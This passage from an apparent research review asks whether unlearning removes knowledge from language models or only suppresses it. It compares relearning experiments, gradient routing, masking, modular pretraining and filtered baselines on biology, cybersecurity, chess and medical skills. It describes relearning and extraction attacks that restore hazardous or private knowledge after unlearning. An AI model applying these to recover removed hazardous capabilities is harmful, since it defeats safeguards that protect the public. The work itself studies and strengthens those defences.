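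They didn't test relearning, so nobody knows whether facts come back faster after an edit in the wrong region. Their setup would suit an experiment that edits one region in one model and the other region in a second model, until both have forgotten the facts about the authors equally well. Deeb and Roger's test could then be run on both. The model from the first step of the original setup, which was never taught those facts, would be the baseline.

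The model might still relearn at the same speed after either edit. Suppose a question about Ada's locker activates two value vectors, each a single number, with a strength of 1. The first holds her locker number, 7, and the second holds 0. Unlearning at the true location changes the first to 0. Unlearning at the wrong location leaves the first at 7 and changes the second to −7. The output is 0 in both cases.

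| Edit | Vectors after unlearning | Steps to relearn to within 5 percent | Vectors after full relearning | Output if someone zeroes the second vector before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True location | 0, 0 | 14 | 3.5, 3.5 | 0 |
| Wrong location | 7, −7 | 14 | 10.5, −3.5 | 7 |

With a step size of 0.1, both networks need 14 steps to relearn the number, even though one still contains it. The output is a plain sum, so each training step depends only on the error and on how active the vectors are, which are the same in both networks. Distinguishing the networks therefore requires a different test, such as zeroing the second vector.

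In the earlier locker network, a silent copy sped up relearning because raising one output weight restored everything behind it. Language models contain many such chains of weights. Facts could therefore return quickly after an edit in the wrong region if the edit blocks a later step that many facts share. They may not return quickly if the edit cancels each fact separately at that step.

This also helps explain why the two main experiments needn't conflict. Guo, Syed and colleagues compared parts with different roles, mostly at different depths in the model. Lee and colleagues drew both regions at random from the whole model, so each region had vectors at every depth, including some early enough to affect lookup. Their result is evidence that it doesn't matter much which vectors an edit changes when the depths are similar, but we can learn little from it about an edit confined to the last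 stage of producing an answer.

### The closest thing to the missing experiment

Boglioni and colleagues added a relearning attack to their experiment in which they knew where the knowledge was stored. During continued pretraining, they had stored details about six groups of invented people in the model, with each group assigned its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. This approach is related to methods that confine knowledge to part of a model from the start. Three of the groups formed the forget set.

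Boglioni and colleagues then compared four methods. Three had no access to the true storage locations: SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO; MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose which modules to change; and AlphaEdit, a model-editing method. The fourth, OracleGrad, applied gradient difference only to the weights that stored the forget set. The researchers scored precision by how well the size or direction of each weight's change distinguished the storage weights from the rest, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect. On email addresses in the smaller model, OracleGrad scored 0.915. SimNPO silenced the answers nearly as well but scored only 0.515, which is more evidence that silencing doesn't require precision.

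The attack retrained each model on details it had memorized about other people, whom the unlearning had not targeted. Each forgotten person's details were then the target of 200 extraction attempts, and the score was how many of the 100 people had details leaked at least once. On email addresses, OracleGrad leaked least, SimNPO somewhat more, and MemFlex and AlphaEdit far more.

This fits the idea that location matters for how long unlearning lasts, but the methods also differ in how they unlearn, and some were worse at suppressing the answers even before the attack. Running gradient difference on an equally large set of wrong weights would separate the effect of location from the effect of the method. Email addresses are also the easiest of the details to predict, and 200 attempts give a model many chances to guess an address from a name. On details made up of digits, which are harder to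 guess, SimNPO and OracleGrad resisted the attack equally well. The larger model leaked no phone numbers after unlearning with MemFlex, one of the weakest methods on email addresses.

Editing the weights at the true location helped with one kind of information but gave no advantage over SimNPO on others. The results are compatible with a modest benefit from editing the right weights but don't establish one.

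### Which way the activations move

An edit can also be located by the direction in which it moves the model's activations, which isn't the same thing as a set of weights. The work by Xiao and colleagues on dominant and minor directions suggests that this matters for relearning. They measured how much of the change along each direction retraining had reversed, using

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}.$$

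Here $v_k$ is a direction, and $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations in the original, unlearned and retrained models. A value of 1 means retraining completely reversed the change, and 0 means it reversed none of it. Recovery was often above 0.9 along the dominant directions and much lower along the minor ones.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy removes the dominant directions from the unlearning loss. They tested it with and without CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates. The table gives accuracy on held-out WMDP cybersecurity questions after retraining on the rest. The original model scored 57.6 percent. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers away from their original directions.

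| Unlearning method | No change | Changed loss | CIR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6 | 53.9 | 50.5 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 52.0 | 37.2 | 31.6 |

Changing the loss alone did very little. When MLP Breaking used both changes, retraining raised the model's score only from 25.9 to 31.6 percent. Direction therefore seems to matter, but a method has to control how the weights change as well as what the loss rewards.

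These results complicate the simple reconciliation, in which location hardly matters for suppressing a fact but matters a great deal for keeping it suppressed. The same weights contribute to both dominant and minor directions, so an edit to the right weights could still be easy to undo if it moved the activations along dominant directions, and an edit to other weights might last if it didn't.

A better explanation may be that unlearning is easy to reverse when it damages something that many facts share. The extraction stage turns information about any athlete into an answer, so repairing it for half of the athletes also repairs it for the others. Dominant directions are shared in a similar way. Changes to how the model looks up each athlete are more specific, so correcting some of them does less to correct the rest. Editing a single matrix, as the unlearning method LUNAR does, can also suppress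 knowledge while leaving it recoverable.

This account fits the results from Guo, Syed and colleagues and from Xiao and colleagues, but it hasn't been tested directly. Researchers could test it by taking facts stored in known weights and comparing four ways of unlearning them, editing either those weights or others, along either dominant or minor directions. If direction matters more than location, both edits along minor directions should resist relearning. The one made to other weights would still leave the facts in the model, however well it resisted relearning.

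## A skill confined to chosen weights during training

Lee et al. and Boglioni et al. knew where their facts were stored, but they tried to remove the facts by further training, which may leave traces in that region. A cleaner test would confine a body of knowledge to one region and then delete the region. This would be a positive control for relearning experiments, a case where the right answer is known in advance. If the knowledge still comes back, its return alone isn't evidence that it was stored elsewhere.

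### Which text may change which weights

In ordinary training, an error signal travels backwards through the network from the output, and every weight changes in response to it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block parts of this signal depending on what the model is reading. At a point $v$ in the network, the signal for a training example $z$ becomes

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}(z)\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v}.$$

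The sum covers the points $u$ that $v$ feeds directly, and the developer chooses the numbers $\alpha$. Setting them all to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 stops the model from learning from the example through that connection. To remove a skill, Cloud and colleagues add neurons to some layers, direct the learning from the unwanted text mainly to the new neurons, delete those neurons after training, and repair the damage with a few steps of training on other text.

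*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a variant called Selective Gradient Masking, which computes the whole error signal as usual and then cancels the updates to particular weights. This disturbs training less than the original method, which blocks the signal partway and so distorts what reaches the earlier layers. It is also stricter, because the original method still let the unwanted text change some of the weights that remain after the deletion.

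Shilov and colleagues used the method to confine knowledge of biology. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons, and treated three kinds of text differently.

| Text | During prediction | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole model active | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled | Whole model active | All weights |
| Labelled as not biology | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |

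After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently. This doesn't cause a general collapse like the one Lo and colleagues caused by pruning, because the model was already trained to work without those weights (last row of the table).

### Biology removed from a Wikipedia model

The main experiment used a model with 254 million weights, trained on 3.7 billion tokens (the word pieces a model reads) of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier supplied the labels. Biology articles made up 3.7 percent of the text, or about 137 million tokens. Of the other articles, 10 percent counted as labelled and the rest as unlabelled.

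For comparison, Shilov and colleagues trained models on filtered data. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They also applied RMU to a model trained on all the data. Then they retrained all the weights of each model on an equal mix of biology and other text, and counted the biology tokens each needed to reach the biology loss of the model trained on all the data.

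Dividing each count by the count for the strictly filtered model gives a ratio like the anamnesis index.

| Model | Retraining steps | Biology tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 0.92 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 1 |
| Masking, then deletion | 350 | 92 million | 1 |

The RMU model needed only a seventh as many tokens as the strictly filtered model, so it must have kept a great deal of biology. The masked model had no such advantage. The ratio of 0.92 for the weak filter may reflect biology that the model learned from articles on medicine and chemistry. It may also be partly an artefact, because all the step counts are multiples of 25 and the gap between 325 and 350 could be a single measurement interval.

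The weak filter is arguably the fairer baseline, since the masked model was also trained on the articles on medicine and chemistry. Dividing by the weak filter's 85 million tokens gives 0.15 for RMU and 1.08 for masking, which leads to the same conclusion.

Even the masked model relearned the biology, but it took about as long as models that had never read the biology articles took to learn it. A skill's return therefore doesn't by itself show that the knowledge was stored outside the reserved weights, though a return much faster than that baseline is evidence that some of it survived.

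The skill's return does show that the region was replaceable. Shilov and colleagues had zeroed both the incoming and the outgoing weights of each reserved neuron, so by the equations for pruned neurons, retraining could not revive it. The same is true of the reserved attention heads, so the model must have relearned biology in its other weights.

However, the experiment has a weakness as a positive control, because the masked model never learned biology well. Before the deletion, its biology loss was about what ordinary training would reach with 15 percent of the compute. After the deletion, it was about what ordinary training would reach with 1 percent. So the region had held some knowledge of biology, but much less than an ordinary model learns, and even before the deletion the model was close to one never taught biology.

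Shilov and colleagues also trained a less restrictive version, with 256 reserved neurons per layer, in which biology text could change some of the shared weights. It learned biology as well as an ordinarily trained model does with 70 percent of the compute, and fell to the equivalent of 12 percent after the deletion. This version had learned more biology and had more opportunity to store it outside the reserved neurons, so it would be a better control, but they report no relearning test for it.

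### Ruling out a generally weaker model

A damaged model may relearn slowly because it learns everything slowly. The masked model was slightly worse than the filtered ones at predicting text on general subjects. Its loss on that text matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5 percent less compute.

This problem had already affected an earlier experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and removed its knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees. After retraining on 64 such stories, their model still had a higher loss on this kind of story than a model treated with RMU. But once they corrected for their model's worse overall performance, the two resisted retraining about equally, and a model trained on filtered data resisted it better than either.

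In a larger model, with 0.7 billion weights, researchers routed the learning from 20 virology-related words and word pieces to a chosen set of weights. Deleting those weights raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on hazardous biology text. After a short repair and retraining on two of the biology documents, the loss was still 0.03 higher on web text and 0.18 higher on biology text. The knowledge was therefore partly localized, but how much survived is unclear without a comparison model that was never taught it.

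Shilov and colleagues checked for general weakness by repeating the retraining on filtered models stopped before the full 9,689 training steps. They stopped the weakly filtered model after 8,500 steps and the strictly filtered one after 8,000, when each was about as good on general subjects as the finished masked model.

The masked model reached the target in about the same number of steps as the matched weak-filter model, so general weakness alone can't explain its slow relearning. But its biology loss fell faster at first than the weak-filter model's, before the two curves converged. Shilov and colleagues infer that the method had removed some of the biology only superficially. A single ratio based on the time to full recovery misses this early difference, so the whole curve is worth reporting.

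### Leakage into the other weights

Masking depends on labels, and no classifier finds every relevant passage. Unlabelled text can change any weight, so what a model learns from unlabelled biology passages could be stored outside the region. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage by training models on English and Spanish children's stories, for which they knew every label, and confining the Spanish to a region.

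They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, deleted the region after training, and measured the loss on Spanish. Then they trained ordinary models on the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, to find how much Spanish would produce the same loss. If $N_{\text{equiv}}$ is that amount and $N_{\text{unlabelled}}$ is the amount of unlabelled Spanish that the masked model read,

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{N_{\text{equiv}}}{N_{\text{unlabelled}}}.$$

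In one run, the model with 64 million weights was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a model trained on filtered data learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

A likely reason for the low figure is what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialize in Spanish, they also help to predict unlabelled Spanish text, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct. As evidence for this, Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text produced much larger updates, relative to the size of the weights, in the reserved weights than in the rest.

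Leakage fell consistently as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. In the largest model, it was between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40 percent of the Spanish was unlabelled. This is encouraging, but the range of model sizes is narrow, and the larger models were also trained on more text.

The measure may also miss some of what leaked. It is based on the loss before any retraining, so it does not count knowledge of Spanish that remains in the weights but that the model cannot access. In their other experiments, Shilov and colleagues adjusted the models' word probabilities after the deletion, because a deletion can make the loss higher than the remaining knowledge would suggest. They skipped this step when measuring leakage, which could make the leakage look smaller.

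Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, come closer to measuring hidden leakage. Their method, GRAM, adds a small removable module to every feed-forward layer for each restricted subject. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module, and a setting determines how often the text also trains the shared weights. They express performance as a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss.

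They varied how often restricted text changed the shared weights in small models trained on children's stories. When it never did, the compute ratio on removed topics was 0.69 with the modules off and 0.78 after brief retraining on those topics. When it always did, the ratios were 0.89 and 0.97. The ratio after relearning therefore rose with leakage, as one would hope. Filtered models, which were never trained on the removed text, went from 0.78 to 0.87 in the same setting, which again shows that some recovery is normal in such models.

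### Larger models and other subjects

Shilov and colleagues' relearning result covers one subject in one small model, and they describe it as a proof of concept. They repeated the removal with articles on the military and warfare and found a similar trade-off between forgetting and general ability, but did not test relearning there. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to unwanted behaviour instead of knowledge, using separate add-on modules for what to keep and what to remove.

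Roland and colleagues extended the tests to models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Their restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. After retraining on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, GRAM models recovered about as much as filtered ones at every size. In a separate comparison at 800 million weights, the same retraining mostly reversed the effects of a conventional unlearning method.

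Resistance to retraining increased with model size for both GRAM and filtering. Part of the increase comes from the test itself, because half a million tokens is a smaller share of a larger model's training data. Roland and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

They also tested GRAM and filtering with half of the training text unlabeled. GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, although this was before any retraining. Absorption would explain the difference, but they have not tested that explanation directly.

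In all these methods, the developer blocks at least some updates to the shared weights. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, allow all of them. They give each source of text its own random selection of neurons, called a sink, from a common pool. Sinks can overlap, and each neuron in the pool is active for a small fraction of the sources. The shared neurons outside the pool are active for every source. Knowledge specific to a source tends to accumulate in its sink, because text from other sources interferes less there.

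They trained a model with a billion weights on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, disabled the sink for the books, and retrained the model on part of their text. Its loss on held-out passages fell along nearly the same curve as that of a model that had never been trained on the books. A standard model that had unlearned the books with NPO recovered within ten steps. Training on the books could change the shared neurons throughout, so the design did not guarantee that the knowledge would stay in the sink. The relearning curve is therefore evidence of localization, not just a check on a method that enforces it. In related experiments on Wikipedia, disabling sinks that overlapped more left slightly more knowledge behind.

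### Adding a removable region after pretraining

These results don't show whether ordinary training confines a skill to a region, because the developers built in the localization from the start. Confining a skill this way in a finished model is much harder. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried it with three large mixture-of-experts models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. The feed-forward layers of such a model consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

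Jin and colleagues added eight experts to each layer, continued training so that hazardous text changed only the new experts and the router, and then removed the new experts. Because a lot of hazardous knowledge remained, they then applied RMU. The table shows percent accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
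| New experts removed | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same, then ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| RMU alone, then ordinary fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

The effect of removing the new experts was specific to them. In Intern-S2, removing the same number of original experts at random lowered accuracy only from 79.4 to 78.9 percent. But the knowledge was clearly not stored only in the new experts.

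The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of general instructions, without the life-science material. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, it returned accuracy almost exactly to its level before RMU, so it seems to have undone the suppression but not the effect of the deletion. In Gemma 4, some of the suppression also remained.

Jin and colleagues emphasize a better result, in which Qwen3.5 reached only 42.8 percent after fine-tuning. To get it, they put the removed experts back before fine-tuning and took them out again afterwards. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but the result doesn't show how the released model would respond to someone else's fine-tuning.

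They also found that putting the experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its accuracy from 32.4 to 80.8 percent, and concluded that those experts store the knowledge. This doesn't follow, because the model had scored 62.9 percent without them before RMU. RMU altered experts in a few early layers, so part of the gain may have come from hazardous text passing through the restored experts instead of the altered ones, which would let the model use knowledge stored elsewhere.

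Jin and colleagues did not have a version of these models trained without hazardous biology. Without one, it is impossible to tell how much of the 63 percent reflects leftover knowledge and how much a model could work out from general science.

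## Models that were never taught the skill

Jin and colleagues had no versions of their models that had never been taught the skill. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained such versions, mostly of small models and for one narrow skill at a time. Models that had once learned a skill usually regained it with much less training than models that had never been taught it needed to learn it. But the models that had never been taught the skill also learned it surprisingly fast, so a quick return is weaker evidence that a skill survived removal than it seems.

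### Withholding one skill from a chess model

The chess models learned to predict the next move in games written with one token per move. In about 7 percent of positions, the player to move is in check and has to move the king, capture the attacking piece or block its path. Marosi and Antal left predictions of these replies out of the training loss but kept every move in the text. A never-taught model therefore had the replies to check in its input, but training never corrected its predictions of them.

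One of their scores is the legal-move mass, the total probability that a model gives to legal moves when the king is in check. Another, which they call competence, considers only legal moves and moves that leave the king under attack:

$$q = \frac{p_{\text{legal}}}{p_{\text{legal}} + p_{\text{unsafe}}}.$$

Longer training makes a model better at nearly everything, so a fair comparison has to hold general progress fixed. The researchers did this using background loss, which is the prediction error on new games, excluding the withheld positions. Two models with the same background loss are about equally good at the rest of chess, even if one is larger or has trained longer.

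Even without feedback, the models learned a lot about answering checks. By the end of its training, a never-taught model with 64 million weights gave 48 percent of its probability to moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, compared with 2 percent for a fully taught model. But it was nearly as good at predicting which legal reply the human player had chosen. The legal reply it rated most likely was the player's move in 64 percent of positions, compared with 68 percent for the fully taught model and 30 percent by chance.

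Reading the replies to check might explain this result, so Marosi and Antal trained other models only on games without checks. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the human player's reply first among the legal replies 65 to 68 percent of the time, almost as often as fully taught models (68 to 71 percent). A model can therefore learn to choose between replies to check almost entirely from games that contain no such replies.

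### What it costs to acquire the skill

To find out how quickly a never-taught model learns the skill, the researchers put the missing predictions back into the loss and trained until the legal-move mass reached 0.6. They define the acquisition cost as

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{tokens needed once the skill's predictions return to the loss}}{\text{tokens an untrained model of the same size needs}}.$$

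This divisor differs from the one in the anamnesis index. An untrained model has learned nothing, while a never-taught baseline has had all the usual training except in the skill. The amount of training a never-taught model needs to acquire the skill therefore measures how well the rest of its training has prepared it.

The most advanced checkpoints (saved versions of a model) learned the skill with between 0.10 and 0.78 percent of the tokens needed from scratch. One model with 64 million weights needed about 270,000 tokens, or two training steps, compared with 110 million from scratch. These figures leave out 50 steps that restarted the optimizer and contained none of the missing predictions. Counting those steps raises the range to between 3.1 and 7.5 percent. Someone who saw the skill appear after two steps and didn't know the model's history could easily conclude that it had been hidden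 in the weights.

The amount of training needed to learn the skill fell steeply as models improved. For a model with 64 million weights, it was 10.9 percent after 97 million tokens of general training, 0.9 percent after 193 million, and 0.25 percent after 644 million, a 44-fold drop even though no version had ever been taught the skill. A never-taught model is therefore a useful baseline only if it is about as advanced as the model being tested.

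A never-taught model can learn the skill more easily as its background loss falls, but its test scores barely show this. When background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85, a never-taught model's odds of choosing a legal escape grew only 1.5-fold, while a small taught model's odds grew fivefold, so the never-taught model fell further behind.

A better predictor uses the score $s$ of a taught model with the same background loss. For a target of 0.6, the logit distance is

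$$x = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} - \ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

Once the taught model has passed the target, $x$ is negative and the cost is roughly $10^{-0.53 + 0.97x}$, an estimate that is typically off by a little more than a factor of two. A taught-model score of 0.8 gives a predicted cost of 3.3 percent, and a score of 0.9 gives 0.5 percent. The never-taught model's score doesn't appear in the formula. Among models scoring near the bottom of the range, ranking by logit distance gave the right order of cost for 85 percent of pairs. Ranking by the models' own scores was right for 53 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

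### A rule with shuffled moves

A more advanced model might learn any new rule faster. To measure this, Marosi and Antal made a control rule by shuffling the names of the moves in a fixed way. In training, each correct reply to a check was replaced with a different move, and a given move always had the same replacement. An untrained model needed the same number of tokens to learn either rule, to within 6 percent. The table shows the results for never-taught models with 9.7 million weights.

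| General training so far | Cost of the true rule | Tokens for the shuffled rule, relative to the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| 77 million tokens | 24.0% | 1.6 |
| 145 million tokens | 10.6% | 2.5 |
| 619 million tokens | 0.79% | 12.7 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the training needed to learn the shuffled rule as a percentage of the training needed from scratch. This fell from about 38 to 10 percent. By the last checkpoint, general training had therefore reduced the training needed by a factor of about 10 even for an arbitrary rule, and by about 127 for the true rule. The difference, a factor of about 13, is specific to answering checks. It may be somewhat too high, because the shuffled rule requires moves that conflict with what the model has learned about chess, and overcoming that also takes training.

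Researchers could run the same control on any unlearned model, but it can't replace a never-taught baseline, even when that baseline is too expensive. The models in the table had never had the skill, yet the most advanced of them learned the true rule 13 times faster than the shuffled one. A gap of that size in an unlearned model would therefore not be evidence that the skill had survived.

Marosi and Antal found the same pattern for facts in a model with 7 billion weights, which they had not trained to predict a country's capital where the text stated it. Once they added these predictions to the training, the final checkpoint reached the target with 1.8 percent of the tokens needed from scratch in one run and 1.1 percent in another. The checkpoint needed 12 times as many tokens to learn a shuffled list of capitals as the true list, while a model starting from scratch needed only 1.3 times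 as many. The training text had included the capitals' names throughout, so the model may already have linked many of them to their countries.

### Models that once had the skill

The researchers then compared never-taught chess models with models that had learned to answer checks and then lost the skill. Some had lost it through continued training without feedback on checks, for 8 million or 64 million tokens. Others had lost it through unlearning, either by gradient ascent or by a method like RMU. The models in each comparison had nearly the same background loss. Because their scores differed, the count for the never-taught model began only when it reached the other model's starting score.

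They ran similar comparisons on two other skills. One was closing a ring of atoms in SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as strings of characters. The other was making verbs agree with their subjects in web text, such as choosing between "is" and "are".

| Skill | Tokens needed by never-taught models, relative to models that once had the skill | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a check | 5 to 20 | 26 |
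| Closing a ring | 4 to 11 | 24 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.8 to 2.7 | 7 |

The reciprocals of these ratios are close to an anamnesis index. They are about 0.05 to 0.2 for chess, 0.09 to 0.25 for molecules and 0.4 to 1.25 for agreement.

The chess range covers only half of the 52 models that had lost the skill. The other half returned to the target during the restart steps, before feedback on checks resumed, so they have no ratio. The molecular ratios are accurate only to within a factor of about 1.5, because models that once had the skill regained it in one to three steps.

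Marosi and Antal link the weak result for agreement to incomplete removal. After removal, models still scored between 0.61 and 0.74, compared with about 0.50 for never-taught models. The matched comparison therefore covers only the last part of the improvement toward the target of 0.85. Never-taught models also learned agreement with only 1.8 to 2.6 percent of the tokens needed when training from scratch, so having learned it before could save few additional tokens.

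The clearest evidence that something survived unlearning comes from training that gave no feedback on checks. Chess models that had unlearned the skill by gradient ascent reached a competence of between 0.81 and 0.91 within 12 steps. Never-taught models changed by less than 0.03, so the training itself could not have taught the skill. This is an unusually clean case of benign relearning because the two kinds of model were the same size and had almost the same general ability.

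Not every surviving skill comes back in this way. After RMU-style unlearning, molecular models still scored below 0.1 after 240 more training steps without feedback on ring closing. Once that feedback returned, they reached the target of 0.6 within three steps.

A never-taught model's accuracy can also change during relearning, as the knowledge-graph experiments showed. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tests attacks that try to restore a forgotten class to a classifier without using the original data. Under these attacks, classifiers retrained without the class rose from 0 to between 12 and 54 percent accuracy on it, depending on the class, and averaged 33 percent. Classifiers that had unlearned the class by fine-tuning averaged 32 percent, no higher than the retrained ones.

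### How much of the network has to change

Marosi and Antal also asked where learning has to happen in a never-taught model. They returned the missing predictions while freezing most of the weights. In some runs they trained a single block (one attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it), and in others they trained small LoRA adapters on every block.

Training a single block in the upper half of the network was enough to reach the target, and so was training adapters of rank 4 or 16 (the rank limits how varied a change an adapter can make). These runs needed 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens as training every weight, but still less than 6 percent of the tokens needed to train from scratch. Training other parts worked badly. In the 64-million-weight model, training only the first block needed 39 to 50 times as many tokens as training every weight, and in smaller models it never reached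 the target.

In these models, the skill was not stored beforehand in the weights that changed, since no part of them had been taught to answer checks and several different blocks could each learn to do it alone. Restoring a skill with a compact change therefore doesn't show that the changed weights had stored it. The model may need the trained block afterwards, but most of what it needs for a good reply was already in the frozen weights.

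Transplanting the weight change shows more clearly that it depends on the other weights and is not a self-contained copy of the skill. The researchers took the change produced by returning the missing predictions, subtracted the change from an equal amount of ordinary training, and added the difference to other checkpoints without training them. In models with 64 million weights, adding a change equal to 1.5 percent of the overall size of the weights raised the legal-move mass to between 0.58 and 0.65 at every later checkpoint of the same run. It had almost no effect on a model that started from different random weights.

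They also disabled part of the model's computation and kept it disabled during learning, which many pruning and unlearning studies don't do. They found eight directions in the activations through which attacked squares influence the model's king moves, then fixed the activations along those directions at their average values. This removed 50 to 64 percent of that influence. But learning to answer checks took only 2.9 percent more tokens than when they disabled eight random directions. So although the model had been using those directions, it hardly needed them to learn the skill.

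### Identical answers from models with different histories

An unlearned model and a never-taught model usually give different answers, and that alone might affect how fast they relearn. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, removed the difference. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities for the next token. The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

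$$D = \sum_w p_{\text{teacher}}(w)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(w)}{p_{\text{student}}(w)},$$

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

In one experiment, the skill was reading and writing Korean. The teacher, a model with 100 million weights, had trained on a billion tokens of English and no Korean. One student started from random weights, and the other had already trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. Both then learned to imitate the teacher on a mix of English and Korean text, so the experienced student learned to predict Korean as badly as its teacher. A second experiment, with models of 300 million weights, used a teacher that had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication and division.

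The loss fell close to zero for both students in both experiments. The researchers then trained the students and the teacher on the missing skill for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and keeping the best result at each step. The experienced student relearned much faster than the other student, which learned at about the same speed as the teacher.

The two locker networks likewise gave the same answers, although only one had a silent copy of Ada's number. General progress, at least as Marosi and Antal measure it, can't explain the gap, because students that make nearly the same predictions also have nearly the same background loss. So even a close imitation of a clean model's behaviour is not evidence that a skill is gone.

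Lee, Foote and colleagues next distilled teacher models that had been unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. Students that started from random weights relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data. Most of what remained in the teachers' weights did not reach the students through the teachers' outputs.

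### The choice of baseline

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried three ways of ensuring that a model was never taught medicine. Document filtering drops every document that a classifier labels as medical. Loss masking keeps medical tokens in the text but leaves them out of the loss, much as the chess experiments did with replies to check. Token removal also leaves medical tokens out of the loss, but replaces each one with a placeholder so that the model never reads it.

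The researchers trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights in each way and applied RMU to models trained on all the data. They then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it matched a model trained on all the data at predicting medical text. The table compares the largest models.

| Baseline | Tokens needed, relative to the RMU model | RMU model's time divided by the baseline's |
|---|---|---|
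| Document filtering | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Loss masking | 3 | 0.33 |
| Token removal | 13 | 0.08 |

The last column is in effect an anamnesis index, and it varies more than eightfold for the same unlearned model, depending on the baseline. RMU seems to have left only a little medical knowledge when the baseline is document filtering, but a great deal when it is token removal.

Neither document filtering nor token removal is an ideal way to produce a model that was never taught medicine. Only about 23 percent of the documents contained no medical tokens, so a model trained on filtered documents still learned some medicine from the rest. After token removal, a model has hardly ever read medical words and may have to learn the vocabulary as well as the subject.

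The RMU model's loss on medical text started about three times as high as the token-removal model's but dropped steeply within a couple of training steps, while the filtered models' loss fell gradually. We would expect a sudden drop from a very high loss if training were undoing damage to the model rather than teaching it medicine.

How much a filter misses depends partly on its settings. In *DETER* (2026), a medical filter set to maximize F1 would have left 15 percent of medical documents in the training text. Rathi and Radford also set their filters to maximize F1, though with different classifiers. *DETER* instead used a stricter setting that removed 99 percent of medical documents, but more than half of what it removed was not medical.

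Even a small leak matters. According to Marosi and Antal, if a model keeps a fraction $f$ of a skill's predictions in its loss, its odds of a legal escape from check are

$$\text{odds}(f) = f \cdot \text{odds}(1) + (1-f)\cdot \text{odds}(0).$$

In small chess models at an advanced stage, a never-taught model's odds were about 1.5 percent of a fully taught model's. Keeping 3 percent of the predictions would raise this to about 4.4 percent. Models that had kept 3 percent needed only a quarter as much training to acquire the skill, so using one as the baseline would raise an anamnesis index of 0.1 to 0.4.

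Another of their experiments shows that text a filter lets through can make a skill appear to need less training than it does. They filtered the programming language Rust to 3 percent of its usual share in the training text of a 7-billion-weight model, then restored the unfiltered text. The model closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1 percent of the tokens that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. But it had already been trained on about 259,000 tokens of Rust that the filter let through. Counting those raises the figure to 28 percent.

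The ability to write working code also returned later than the ability to predict code. Half of the prediction gap closed after 9.4 million tokens, but the share of the model's Rust programs that compiled was 18 percent at the start and 17 percent after 63 million tokens. It reached 37 percent after 500 million, compared with 41 percent for the unfiltered model after the same further training. The full run used 13 percent as many tokens as the model's earlier training, a much larger share than the 0.055 percent of pretraining that filtered models with 6.9 billion weights withstood in another study.

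### Are skills spread through the network?

Rathi and Radford argue that the way models are organized prevents anyone from cleanly extracting a capability after training. On this view, training produces weights that are useful for predicting text in general, and each weight supports many skills, so permanently removing one skill would mean rebuilding much of what the others depend on. Lee, Foote and colleagues also see quick relearning as a sign that information remains in the weights, and mention entanglement between skills as one possible reason.

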